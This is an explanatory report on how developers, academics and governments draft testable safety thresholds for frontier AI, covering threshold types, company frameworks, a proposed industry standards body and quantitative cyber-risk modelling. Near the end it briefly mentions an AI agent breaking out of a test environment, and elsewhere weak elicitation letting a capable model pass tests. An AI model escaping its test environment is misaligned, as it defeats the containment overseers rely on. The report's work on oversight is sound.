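# Writing shared, testable safety criteria for frontier AI: how companies and academics draft them and why common thresholds are hard to agree

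## What a safety criterion is and why companies and academics write them together

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A safety criterion states what a developer must show about such a model, including the test to use and the result required, before taking a step such as training it further, letting staff use it, or releasing it. Developers write most of these criteria themselves and publish them in safety frameworks, which have names such as Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, and Frontier Safety Framework. Outside researchers and some governments have helped shape these documents since the first appeared in 2023.

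OpenAI has had to apply one such criterion, the Critical level for cybersecurity in its *Preparedness Framework*. The harm is severe damage from cyberattacks on well-defended systems. The capability is, roughly, finding unknown security flaws in many such systems and building working attacks on them with no person guiding each step. The test is a set of evaluations that OpenAI runs, and the result that triggers action is the company's own judgement that the model has the capability. OpenAI must then strengthen its safeguards while the model is still in development, whatever the plans for release. (Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model, such as refusals, monitoring, restricted access, or protection of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.) According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's rules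 also call for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the required standard.

OpenAI first acted on this criterion before it was sure the criterion applied. In August 2026, after evaluating an unreleased model, Astra, it concluded only that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After further evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model met the threshold. OpenAI treated the threshold as a condition on release rather than a ban. On 3 September it released Astra with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections, and in October it released a cheaper model at the same level, GPT-6.1 Terra, to subscribers and developers.

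In this criterion, OpenAI describes the ability in words but names no test or score, so an outsider who saw all the evaluations might still disagree about whether Astra had crossed the line. xAI set a numerical threshold for biology and chemistry. With SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it built a benchmark of benign and restricted questions, and it accepts a model for deployment if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, includes the rule. Anyone with the benchmark could check the number, but it measures how often the model refuses a fixed list of questions, and a determined person can rephrase a question. A precise threshold can therefore have very little construct validity, which is the extent to which a test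 measures what its makers say it measures.

OpenAI's and xAI's rules also apply at different steps of a safety decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, describes most frameworks as having two steps. The developer first asks whether the model, without safeguards, has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the developer asks whether the model with its safeguards is acceptable to deploy or train further. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this an "if-then" structure. Its advantage is that a company need not pay for heavy safeguards before the danger exists. OpenAI's Critical level is part of the "if" step, while xAI's 1 in 20 figure is part of the "then" step.

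### Four ways to state a threshold

The drafter of a safety criterion has to choose which quantity to use for its threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four such quantities.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. Developers can measure it easily and know the figure before training starts. Models trained with more computation have so far tended to be more capable, which is the reason for using such a threshold. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so the threshold misses small dangerous models and catches large harmless ones. The Forum would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

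At the other extreme, a risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm, which is what people care about. It requires the chance that deploying the model leads to at least a given number of deaths, or a given amount of economic damage, to stay below a stated figure. Aviation regulators can set limits on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of failures whose causes engineers understand. Nobody has such records for frontier AI. When developers do estimate a risk numerically, they often rely on expert judgement rather than past frequencies. Choosing the acceptable figure is also a value judgement, which better data would not settle.

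A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards when a model reaches it. Testers can give the model tasks and see what it does, or measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. But risk also depends on how the model is released and how well society can defend itself, and a threshold based on ability alone doesn't account for either. The same model is more dangerous as downloadable weights, which nobody can recall, than behind a monitored service.

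Meta adopted outcome thresholds in February 2025. Under this approach, the developer lists outcomes it will not tolerate, writes scenarios that lead to them, and tests whether its model would uniquely enable one. An advantage is that the scenarios can stay the same while models change. However, Meta judges uniqueness by comparing its model with everything else available, including other companies' frontier models, so a model that would cross the threshold today might not cross it next month if a rival has released an equally capable one.

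Capability thresholds became the usual choice as a compromise, because capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. The Forum represents the companies that made this choice, but regulators have made a similar one. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add risk estimates. Outside critics mainly object to the wording. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects criticisms of the early frameworks, including that reasonable observers could disagree about what OpenAI had meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. This objection is to how companies have written capability thresholds so far, and they may be able to write them better.

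In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure on which to base a shared limit, log-perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a chunk of text), and log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means the model predicts the text better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics at around 0.76, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a value that none will go below until they can monitor their models well enough.

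Perplexity as a measure is similar to the compute threshold but improves on it in one respect. Mowshowitz's (2026) *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR staff member who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Pachocki himself listed serious gaps, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Developers use different data, so their figures are not comparable, and letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without changing its perplexity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he named no first limit and no date, so he has proposed a measure but not the result that would trigger action.

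### From company policies to the Seoul Commitments

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first that September, and OpenAI followed with a beta version of its framework in December. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to assess their models' risks, define thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable without mitigation, apply mitigations, and publish frameworks describing all this by the Paris summit in February 2025. Seventeen Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments in 2024.

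By METR's count of 9 December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. Of the other eight signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had published none (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR compared the twelve on nine elements:

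| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Provision for updates | 12 | none |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
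| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in evaluations | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Elicitation, in the bottom row, matters more than it may seem to. It is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, and too little of it can make a dangerous model look safe. A company can set a strict capability threshold and never find that a model crosses it because its testers did not try very hard.

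METR counted only whether an element was present, which is an easy standard to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the same number of frameworks in the same month and found commitments so vague that its assessors often could not tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that frameworks were fuller by July 2026, but some still lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. The documents also change quickly. METR's count covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was also rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety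 rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### What companies and academics each bring

Companies have the compute to run large tests, and they have their models, often months before anyone else can use them. They can also see how customers use a model after release, and they have results they do not publish. Developers usually treat figures like OpenAI's log-perplexity series as trade secrets, and no comparable series from another developer is public. An academic could not have worked out from published papers the log-perplexity at which dangerous abilities tend to appear.

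Companies mostly lack independence from the products they assess. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who decide whether a model has passed are also responsible for its sales. Competition makes this worse, because a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and later gave the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Companies also have no special standing to decide how much risk the public should bear in return for the benefits. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this and wants public debate to settle the question.

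Academics bring knowledge of the harm. A virologist knows which steps in making a pathogen beginners fail at, and a threshold that ignores those steps will measure the wrong thing. Psychologists and statisticians have spent decades studying what can be concluded from a test score, and the idea of construct validity comes from that work. University researchers also do not lose revenue when a model fails. Much of this outside work comes from non-profit organisations such as METR and SecureBio, which have some of the same strengths.

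Academics' weaknesses are nearly the opposite of the companies'. They see most models only after release, through the public product with its safeguards on. Few can pay for large evaluations, and few know the techniques a developer's own staff would use to get the best results from a model. Academic publishing is slow compared with revisions to a policy like Anthropic's, which went through four versions between February and May 2026. Academics also can't delay a release. They can negotiate access, and in early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. But an evaluator who needs a company's permission has some reason not to offend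 it, so access can slightly reduce the independence that makes outside evaluation valuable.

Companies and academics have a practical reason to draft safety criteria together. A company working alone can write a criterion that it knows how to run but few outsiders trust. Without a company's involvement, academics can produce one that is sound in theory but that nobody with a frontier model applies.

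Joint drafting does not by itself produce a good criterion, and it is still hard to say what makes one testable. In guidance that Pistillo cites, the British government asks for thresholds in the form of "specific, testable observations", so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It is not clear that OpenAI's Critical level meets this test. In its November 2026 proposal for shared standards, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the company wrote that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". People disagree about how much judgement a criterion can contain before it stops constraining anyone.

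Developers with similar aims set different thresholds partly because they measure risk from different starting points. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in mid-2025 Anthropic made its initial risk assessments against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft and Meta assessed what a model added to the tools already available. Two companies that both want to prevent a biological attack could therefore test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions. A fixed baseline puts a company at a disadvantage if others don't keep to it, but a moving baseline allows many small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, to add up. Google says in its framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Developers would meet that condition if they could agree on where to set a common floor, which is a minimum threshold, measured in a shared way, that all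 of them accept and any may exceed.

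## Assembling the group that drafts the criteria

The make-up of the group that drafts a shared criterion affects what the criterion requires. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) found significant ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when, and who should do it.

Several groups already write shared guidance or criteria for AI safety. The Frontier Model Forum writes reports on how to design and apply safety frameworks. The European Union asked independent experts to chair the drafting of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and developers commented on the drafts. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, writes a safety benchmark. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models, wrote a risk management framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing.

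| Arrangement | Convener | Writers | Others with a say | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | The Forum, with its member companies | Outside experts | Finished reports |
| EU Code of Practice | European Commission | Independent expert chairs | Developers, academics and civil society, through comments | Successive drafts and the final text |
| MLCommons | The consortium | Working groups of company staff and academics | Other members | Successive versions of the benchmark, without the hidden questions |
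| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | The two organisations | The two organisations | Not clear | The finished framework |

### Who convenes the group and who pays

Whoever convenes the group chooses its question as well as its members. The Frontier Model Forum introduced its series of technical reports as a study of how companies can put their existing frameworks into practice, and argued that more uniform practice would let outsiders compare companies' assurances. This work is useful, but a group that companies convene to make their frameworks more consistent is unlikely to spend much time on whether the thresholds in them are too lenient.

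Governments ask experts a different question, such as how to strengthen a law. In September 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws and convened experts to advise on it. They included the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and Jason Goldman, a former White House official who had earlier worked at Google and Twitter. The recommendations, published on 18 November, propose that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, and that developers should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The question probably influenced the recommendations here too, since experts asked to strengthen a law seldom reply that it is unnecessary. California would still have to find people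 to write the standards, and some of those who know most about frontier models work for the companies.

Paying for the work raises a similar difficulty. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis argued that the AI body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to attract world-class technical staff and buy the computing power for large-scale tests.

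The obvious alternative is public funding. The United States already has a government testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that some industry insiders doubt it has the expertise or funding to examine the newest models properly. These doubts may well be justified, though they come from an industry whose leading companies want to set up their own body. A larger budget for CAISI would also address them.

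If industry does pay, the group's independence depends heavily on whether a company can stop paying. American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that dislikes a ruling still owes its fees. Members of a voluntary body can leave and stop paying. If the body has only three or four large contributors, losing one could remove a big part of its budget, and the people drafting a strict criterion would know that.

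### Who writes the text and who can object

Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, because everyone else has to give reasons for changing it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Safety Frameworks Workstream* describes work that draws heavily on member firms and outside experts, with the Forum seeking out researchers and policymakers. It does not specify who writes the first draft, or what happens when an outside expert and a member company disagree. Comparing the Forum's publications doesn't help much either. The Forum issued a paper on the components of frameworks in November 2024, one on thresholds in February 2025 and a longer report on thresholds later that year. They show how its thinking developed, but each is a finished document, so outsiders cannot tell which sentences a company removed.

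The European Commission published three drafts of the Code, starting in November 2024, and the final text in July 2025. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models would have to assess. By the third draft, in March 2025, the chairs had moved it to a list of additional risks that developers might consider. The final text requires developers to treat four risks as systemic in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The drafts show roughly when assessing discrimination stopped being compulsory, but they don't record who asked for the change. It is therefore unclear from them whether the chairs gave way to developers or decided for themselves that discrimination was a poor fit for the tests.

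Developers had no vote on the Code. They could comment like the other participants, attend separate workshops with the chairs, and refuse to sign the final text, as Meta did. Refusing to sign is weaker than a veto, since the Code exists without Meta. The option to refuse still gives companies influence during the drafting, because chairs who want signatures will try to anticipate what would deter companies from signing.

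Less is on record about MLCommons and the Chinese partners. MLCommons released a trial version of its benchmark in April 2024, covering seven categories of hazard, and the first full version that December, covering twelve. Its members can therefore argue about the results of one version while they write the next. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI first published their framework in July 2025, as version 1.0. Because only two organisations are involved, either could presumably block a passage by refusing to put its name to the framework.

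Hassabis proposes that the standards body first develop its evaluations in consultation with the leading developers. Later, once it had enough expertise, it would write its own held-out tests, whose questions the developers never see and so cannot train their models to answer. This order is sensible because a new body would not know how to test a frontier model well. The risk is that the second stage never arrives. Hassabis gives no date for it, and the companies would provide most of the body's funding, including for the staff who are meant to replace their advice.

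The proposal deals with objections mainly through the board. Hassabis asks for independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wants independent members to form the majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. These members could outvote the companies, but they would be less independent in practice if they had to rely on company staff to explain the test results.

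Besides the thresholds, the board would control which developers have to comply. Under the proposal, a model counts as "Frontier-class" when it scores above certain levels on benchmarks that the body chooses, and the scheme covers only developers of such models. Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. A developer with no seat on the board could be subject to criteria that its competitors helped write.

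### What the group publishes and how it uses secret results

Drafting groups often meet in private so that people will speak freely. In December 2024, Concordia AI and the AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop in Singapore on safety testing, with more than 20 researchers and professionals from over six countries. The organisers published a summary under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what someone said but not who said it. The summary includes the view that formal testing standards may be premature, and that letting different approaches develop would produce better standards later. This might be good scientific advice, but a developer that wanted to avoid a standard would also recommend it, and readers can't tell which kind of participant put it forward.

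Publishing every comment with the commenter's name would solve this, but company staff would then say only what their lawyers had approved. As a compromise, a group can keep the discussion private but publish each draft with a list of the substantive changes, the reason for each one, and whether companies, academics or officials asked for it. None of the four arrangements appears to publish all of this.

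Confidential test results are more difficult to handle, because drafters can't set a sensible threshold without them. On a test of biological knowledge, for example, a threshold below every current model's score would trigger safeguards for all developers at once, while one far above those scores might trigger nothing for years. To judge a proposed threshold, the group needs recent scores, including those of unreleased models. If only one company knows these scores, it can steer the group towards a threshold that suits it without saying anything false.

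Hassabis would have the standards body do the testing, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security. Developers would give it a model up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Over time it would gather comparable scores from several companies, which no single company has. Thirty days leaves little time to rewrite a criterion for the model under review, but Hassabis expects the body to update its evaluations about every quarter at first, so results from one model could inform the criteria for the next.

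Another route is to place outsiders inside the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to giving third-party evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. An embedded evaluator sees results while a model is still in training and could warn a drafting group that a proposed threshold was badly placed. The confidentiality terms determine whether the evaluator may give that warning, so a drafting group that wants this help should settle them before it starts.

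Some material has to stay secret even once the criterion is final. A published list of the exact questions on which a model gives useful help with a pathogen would be of some use to an attacker, and developers could train their models on it. MLCommons keeps part of its question set hidden to prevent such training. The public can then read what a test covers and how the group scores it, but has to trust somebody's word about the questions.

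### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis's proposal has since become a plan for an actual organisation, but has lost several of its safeguards. He published it on 14 July 2026 and told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of the year. Three days later, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing. The SEC would have overseen the new body. It is a strange choice for biology and cyber offence, but it was chosen because, as Fortune (2026) explains, it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them.

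The government route then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to insufficient support inside the administration for a draft executive order. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of reporting by the American technology publication The Information, gives more weight to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true. According to the Chinese account, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further part.

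Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a safety standards body when Amodei called for industry coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch a body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

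SAFA would reportedly support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify independent auditors. It would also set the benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment. The work on existing promises is the closest to drafting criteria in the sense used here. A shared interpretation of those promises would be useful even if it added no new obligations.

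The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted SAFA to add to the tests CAISI already runs, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the work. The decision affects the quality of SAFA's criteria as well as its budget. If SAFA doesn't run tests, it will have to rely on the companies, CAISI or outside evaluators for information about model performance, and it won't be obvious who should run the independent held-out tests in Hassabis's plan.

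People familiar with the discussions named four candidates for chief executive and chair: Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State; and David Friedberg, a venture investor. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, the founder and chief executive of METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. 李 reports that the companies had not formally approached some of the people on the list, so it is better treated as tentative.

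The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many open-source developers, although they could be included later if they built a sufficiently capable model. Some people in the industry worry that rivals, especially open-source developers, would struggle to help write the standards. One person who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum was more broadly sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new institution whether or not it solves the problem.

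SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. It was still a plan at the end of September, when Stan noted that nobody had set out its enforcement powers, and none of the three companies seems to have announced an opening since. A separate White House accord on AI has moved faster. On 3 December officials met its six signatories, which include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors will need criteria to audit against, and it is not clear that a shared set will exist by then.

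The current plan resembles FINRA less than the July proposal did. FINRA can fine firms or expel them from the business, and the SEC has to approve most of its rules. Hassabis proposed versions of both features, with federal oversight from the start and a later requirement that models pass the assessment before being deployed in the United States. SAFA, as reported, has no overseer and no known way to compel companies to comply. It could still write good criteria, but a company that failed to meet them would mainly risk embarrassment.

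### How the drafting goes wrong

A company can have a veto even if no rule grants it one. If the White House really is waiting for three developers to agree, each of them can delay government action by continuing to disagree. Zuckerberg and Huang may have had a similar effect from outside the group. A drafting body can remove the formal veto by letting a majority adopt a criterion over a member's objection and publishing the objection beside it, but it can't stop the member from leaving. Some critics therefore think the whole approach can achieve only a limited amount. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

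Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the people as well as the structure. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may sincerely want common limits and also benefit from limits that hold back its rivals. Amodei's stated preferences count against the simplest version of this charge, because he is asking for an outside authority to bind his own company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that he wanted a federal agency able to block a release from its first day, and in November he outlined legislation that would include compulsory risk assessment, testing and auditing. Karpf's concern still applies to the details, since a company knows the most about its own models and is well placed to suggest limits it can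 accept.

Academics and other outsiders can lose their independence more gradually. The candidates for SAFA's scientific adviser show how hard this is to avoid. Barnes runs an organisation that needs developers' permission to study their unreleased models, and Christiano sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. These ties don't suggest that either would give bad advice, and both are plausible choices because they know the subject so well. A body that excluded everyone with such ties would have few people left who had evaluated a frontier model. It can instead disclose the ties, keep people away from decisions about companies they depend on, and pay outside experts from a common fund so that no single developer can stop their pay. California is trying something similar for auditors with AB 1405, a recently signed law that creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards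 for their independence. Access to models is harder to pool than money, because a developer can always find a security reason to withdraw it.

The remaining danger is that everyone agrees because the text is vague. The Frontier Model Forum found a growing consensus on the high-level structure of safety frameworks but significant variation in how companies apply them, as one would expect if companies had agreed on headings and left the contents open. The White House accord is a clearer example of vague wording. Its signatories are to announce, by the end of December, internal controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders oppose joint standards, could both accept this, perhaps because it does not specify whose expectations count. An agent that breaks out of a test environment might surprise the public but not the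 engineers who had seen an earlier version do the same.

Before they publish, drafters can check whether their wording hides a dispute. They can show each member the results of a few past models, ask each one separately whether the models met the criterion, and compare the answers. If company staff and academics disagree about a model after seeing the same results, the wording has hidden a dispute. The Singapore workshop's caution about early standards applies here, because the evidence is sometimes too thin to support a number. In that case, it would be more honest to leave the number blank, and print the rival proposals and a date for filling it in, than to write "significant" and let each company decide what that means.

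## Turning a feared harm into a threshold

A drafting group may agree on the harm it fears, such as a wave of ransomware attacks, but testers can only measure what a model does. To set a threshold, someone has to estimate how much harm a given level of ability would lead to. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that a company should first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the routes by which a model could cause the harm, and then set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed that limit.

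Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold should inform capability thresholds but not replace them, because risk estimates are still much less reliable than test results. They also would not let the estimate dictate where a capability threshold is set. A company might keep a threshold that looks too lenient given the estimate because the same capability has large benefits, or because it has good reason to distrust the estimate. This discretion is sensible while the estimates are poor, but a company that dislikes an estimate can nearly always find a reason to distrust it. A shared criterion could at least require the company to publish that reason.

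The estimate itself takes more work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for making one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues developed the steps using cyberattacks and intend them to apply to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well.

### From a scenario to a chain of stages

Drafters first choose scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a means of attack. For cyber offence, Murray and colleagues took their actors from a scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states, and their targets from official lists of critical infrastructure. Pairing these with types of attack gave 560 combinations. They dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence systems, and favoured attacks that have happened before and that AI could make more skilful or more frequent.

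This selection leans towards familiar attacks. An attack in which an AI agent uses a self-spreading program against self-driving cars has no precedent, so it would probably be left out. Murray and colleagues accept this bias because they look only 12 months ahead. A criterion meant to last several years would need more unfamiliar scenarios, even though nobody can estimate them well.

The number of scenarios a limit covers also affects how strict it should be. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast). They later set a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is about the same as the old limits combined. Drafters who applied a limit for one hazard to a whole domain would be far stricter than they intended.

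The next step is to break each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate: how many actors would try, how often each would try in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success would do. The chance of success usually has to be divided further into stages, such as getting into a network and then moving between its machines. Narrow stages are easier to match with a test. But an expert can estimate how often criminals get into a company's network without knowing every route, and a question that specifies the routes will miss some. Experts answering narrow questions may also imagine different attacks, so their combined answers may describe an attack that could not happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a stage when data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how.

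### The risk without AI and what AI adds

The analysts then estimate what every quantity would be without AI, using past frequencies, case studies and incident reports. To test whether expert review would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer, and noticing a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

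Koessler and colleagues point out a further danger in a baseline that moves as other models appear. If companies include the models they expect their rivals to release, each can justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will too. They also recommend stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

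In the fourth step, the analysts choose an indicator that a test can measure. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks that researchers generally accept, whose tasks resemble the attacker's, and on which the best models still score well below the maximum. Studies that compare people working with and without a model are closer to the real harm, but they are expensive, and each applies to one model that will soon be out of date. The drawback of a benchmark is that somebody has to judge what a score means for an attacker.

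Estimating uplift, the fifth step, consists mostly of that judgement. An expert might be told the hardest coding task that an imaginary model can solve more than nine times in ten, and then estimate how likely a criminal group with this model would be to develop a certain type of malware. The expert does this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Analysts can draw a line through the answers and use it to estimate the likelihood for any new model from its score. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and then revise them. Each gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies in that range.

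This can take experts up to a month of part-time work for one scenario. In a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues had nine cybersecurity experts do it for a single scenario and experimented with using language models to produce estimates for more. One human expert checked the language models' figures for implausible values. In Murray and colleagues' comparison, language models gave substantially lower estimates than human experts of how useful a model that had mastered a well-known hacking benchmark would be to attackers. A drafting group should probably not base a limit on AI models on such estimates until it knows whether the experts or the language models were right.

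### Adding up

The last step combines the estimates. For one type of attack, the expected harm in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by each success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the values with and without it:

ΔE[H] = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without. Small changes compound because the quantities multiply. If AI leads to 20% more attempts and raises the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.12, expected harm rises by 44%.

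When an attacker has to complete every stage, P is the product of the stages' chances of success, each estimated assuming the earlier ones succeeded. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of taking over a company's network. Reconnaissance always succeeds, and the chances after that are 0.60 for getting in, 0.50 for running malicious code, 0.70 for gaining higher privileges, 0.65 for moving to other machines, 0.90 for collecting data, 0.85 for getting the data out, and 0.80 for profiting from it. The product is 0.084, or about 1 in 12. An AI model that made getting in certain would raise it only to 0.14, because the attacker could still fail at later stages.

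Alternative routes combine differently. When any one route is enough, the attacker fails only if all of them fail, so the chance of success is

P = 1 − ∏(1 − p)

where p is the chance of each route. Suppose that phishing gets an attacker into the network half the time and exploiting a software flaw does so a fifth of the time. Together they give 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.60. Adding the two chances would give 0.70, which counts twice the cases where both would have worked.

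The formula for alternative routes holds only if the routes are independent. They often aren't, since a company that trains its staff against phishing probably also repairs its software promptly. The true figure is then lower than the formula gives. If both routes lead to the same later stages, analysts should combine the routes first and then multiply by the rest of the chain. In this example that gives 0.084, whereas treating phishing and the software flaw as two separate, complete attacks would give 0.096. If an attacker can take only one route, such as either copying data over the internet or bribing an employee to carry it out, neither formula applies, and the analyst uses the chance for the route the attacker picks.

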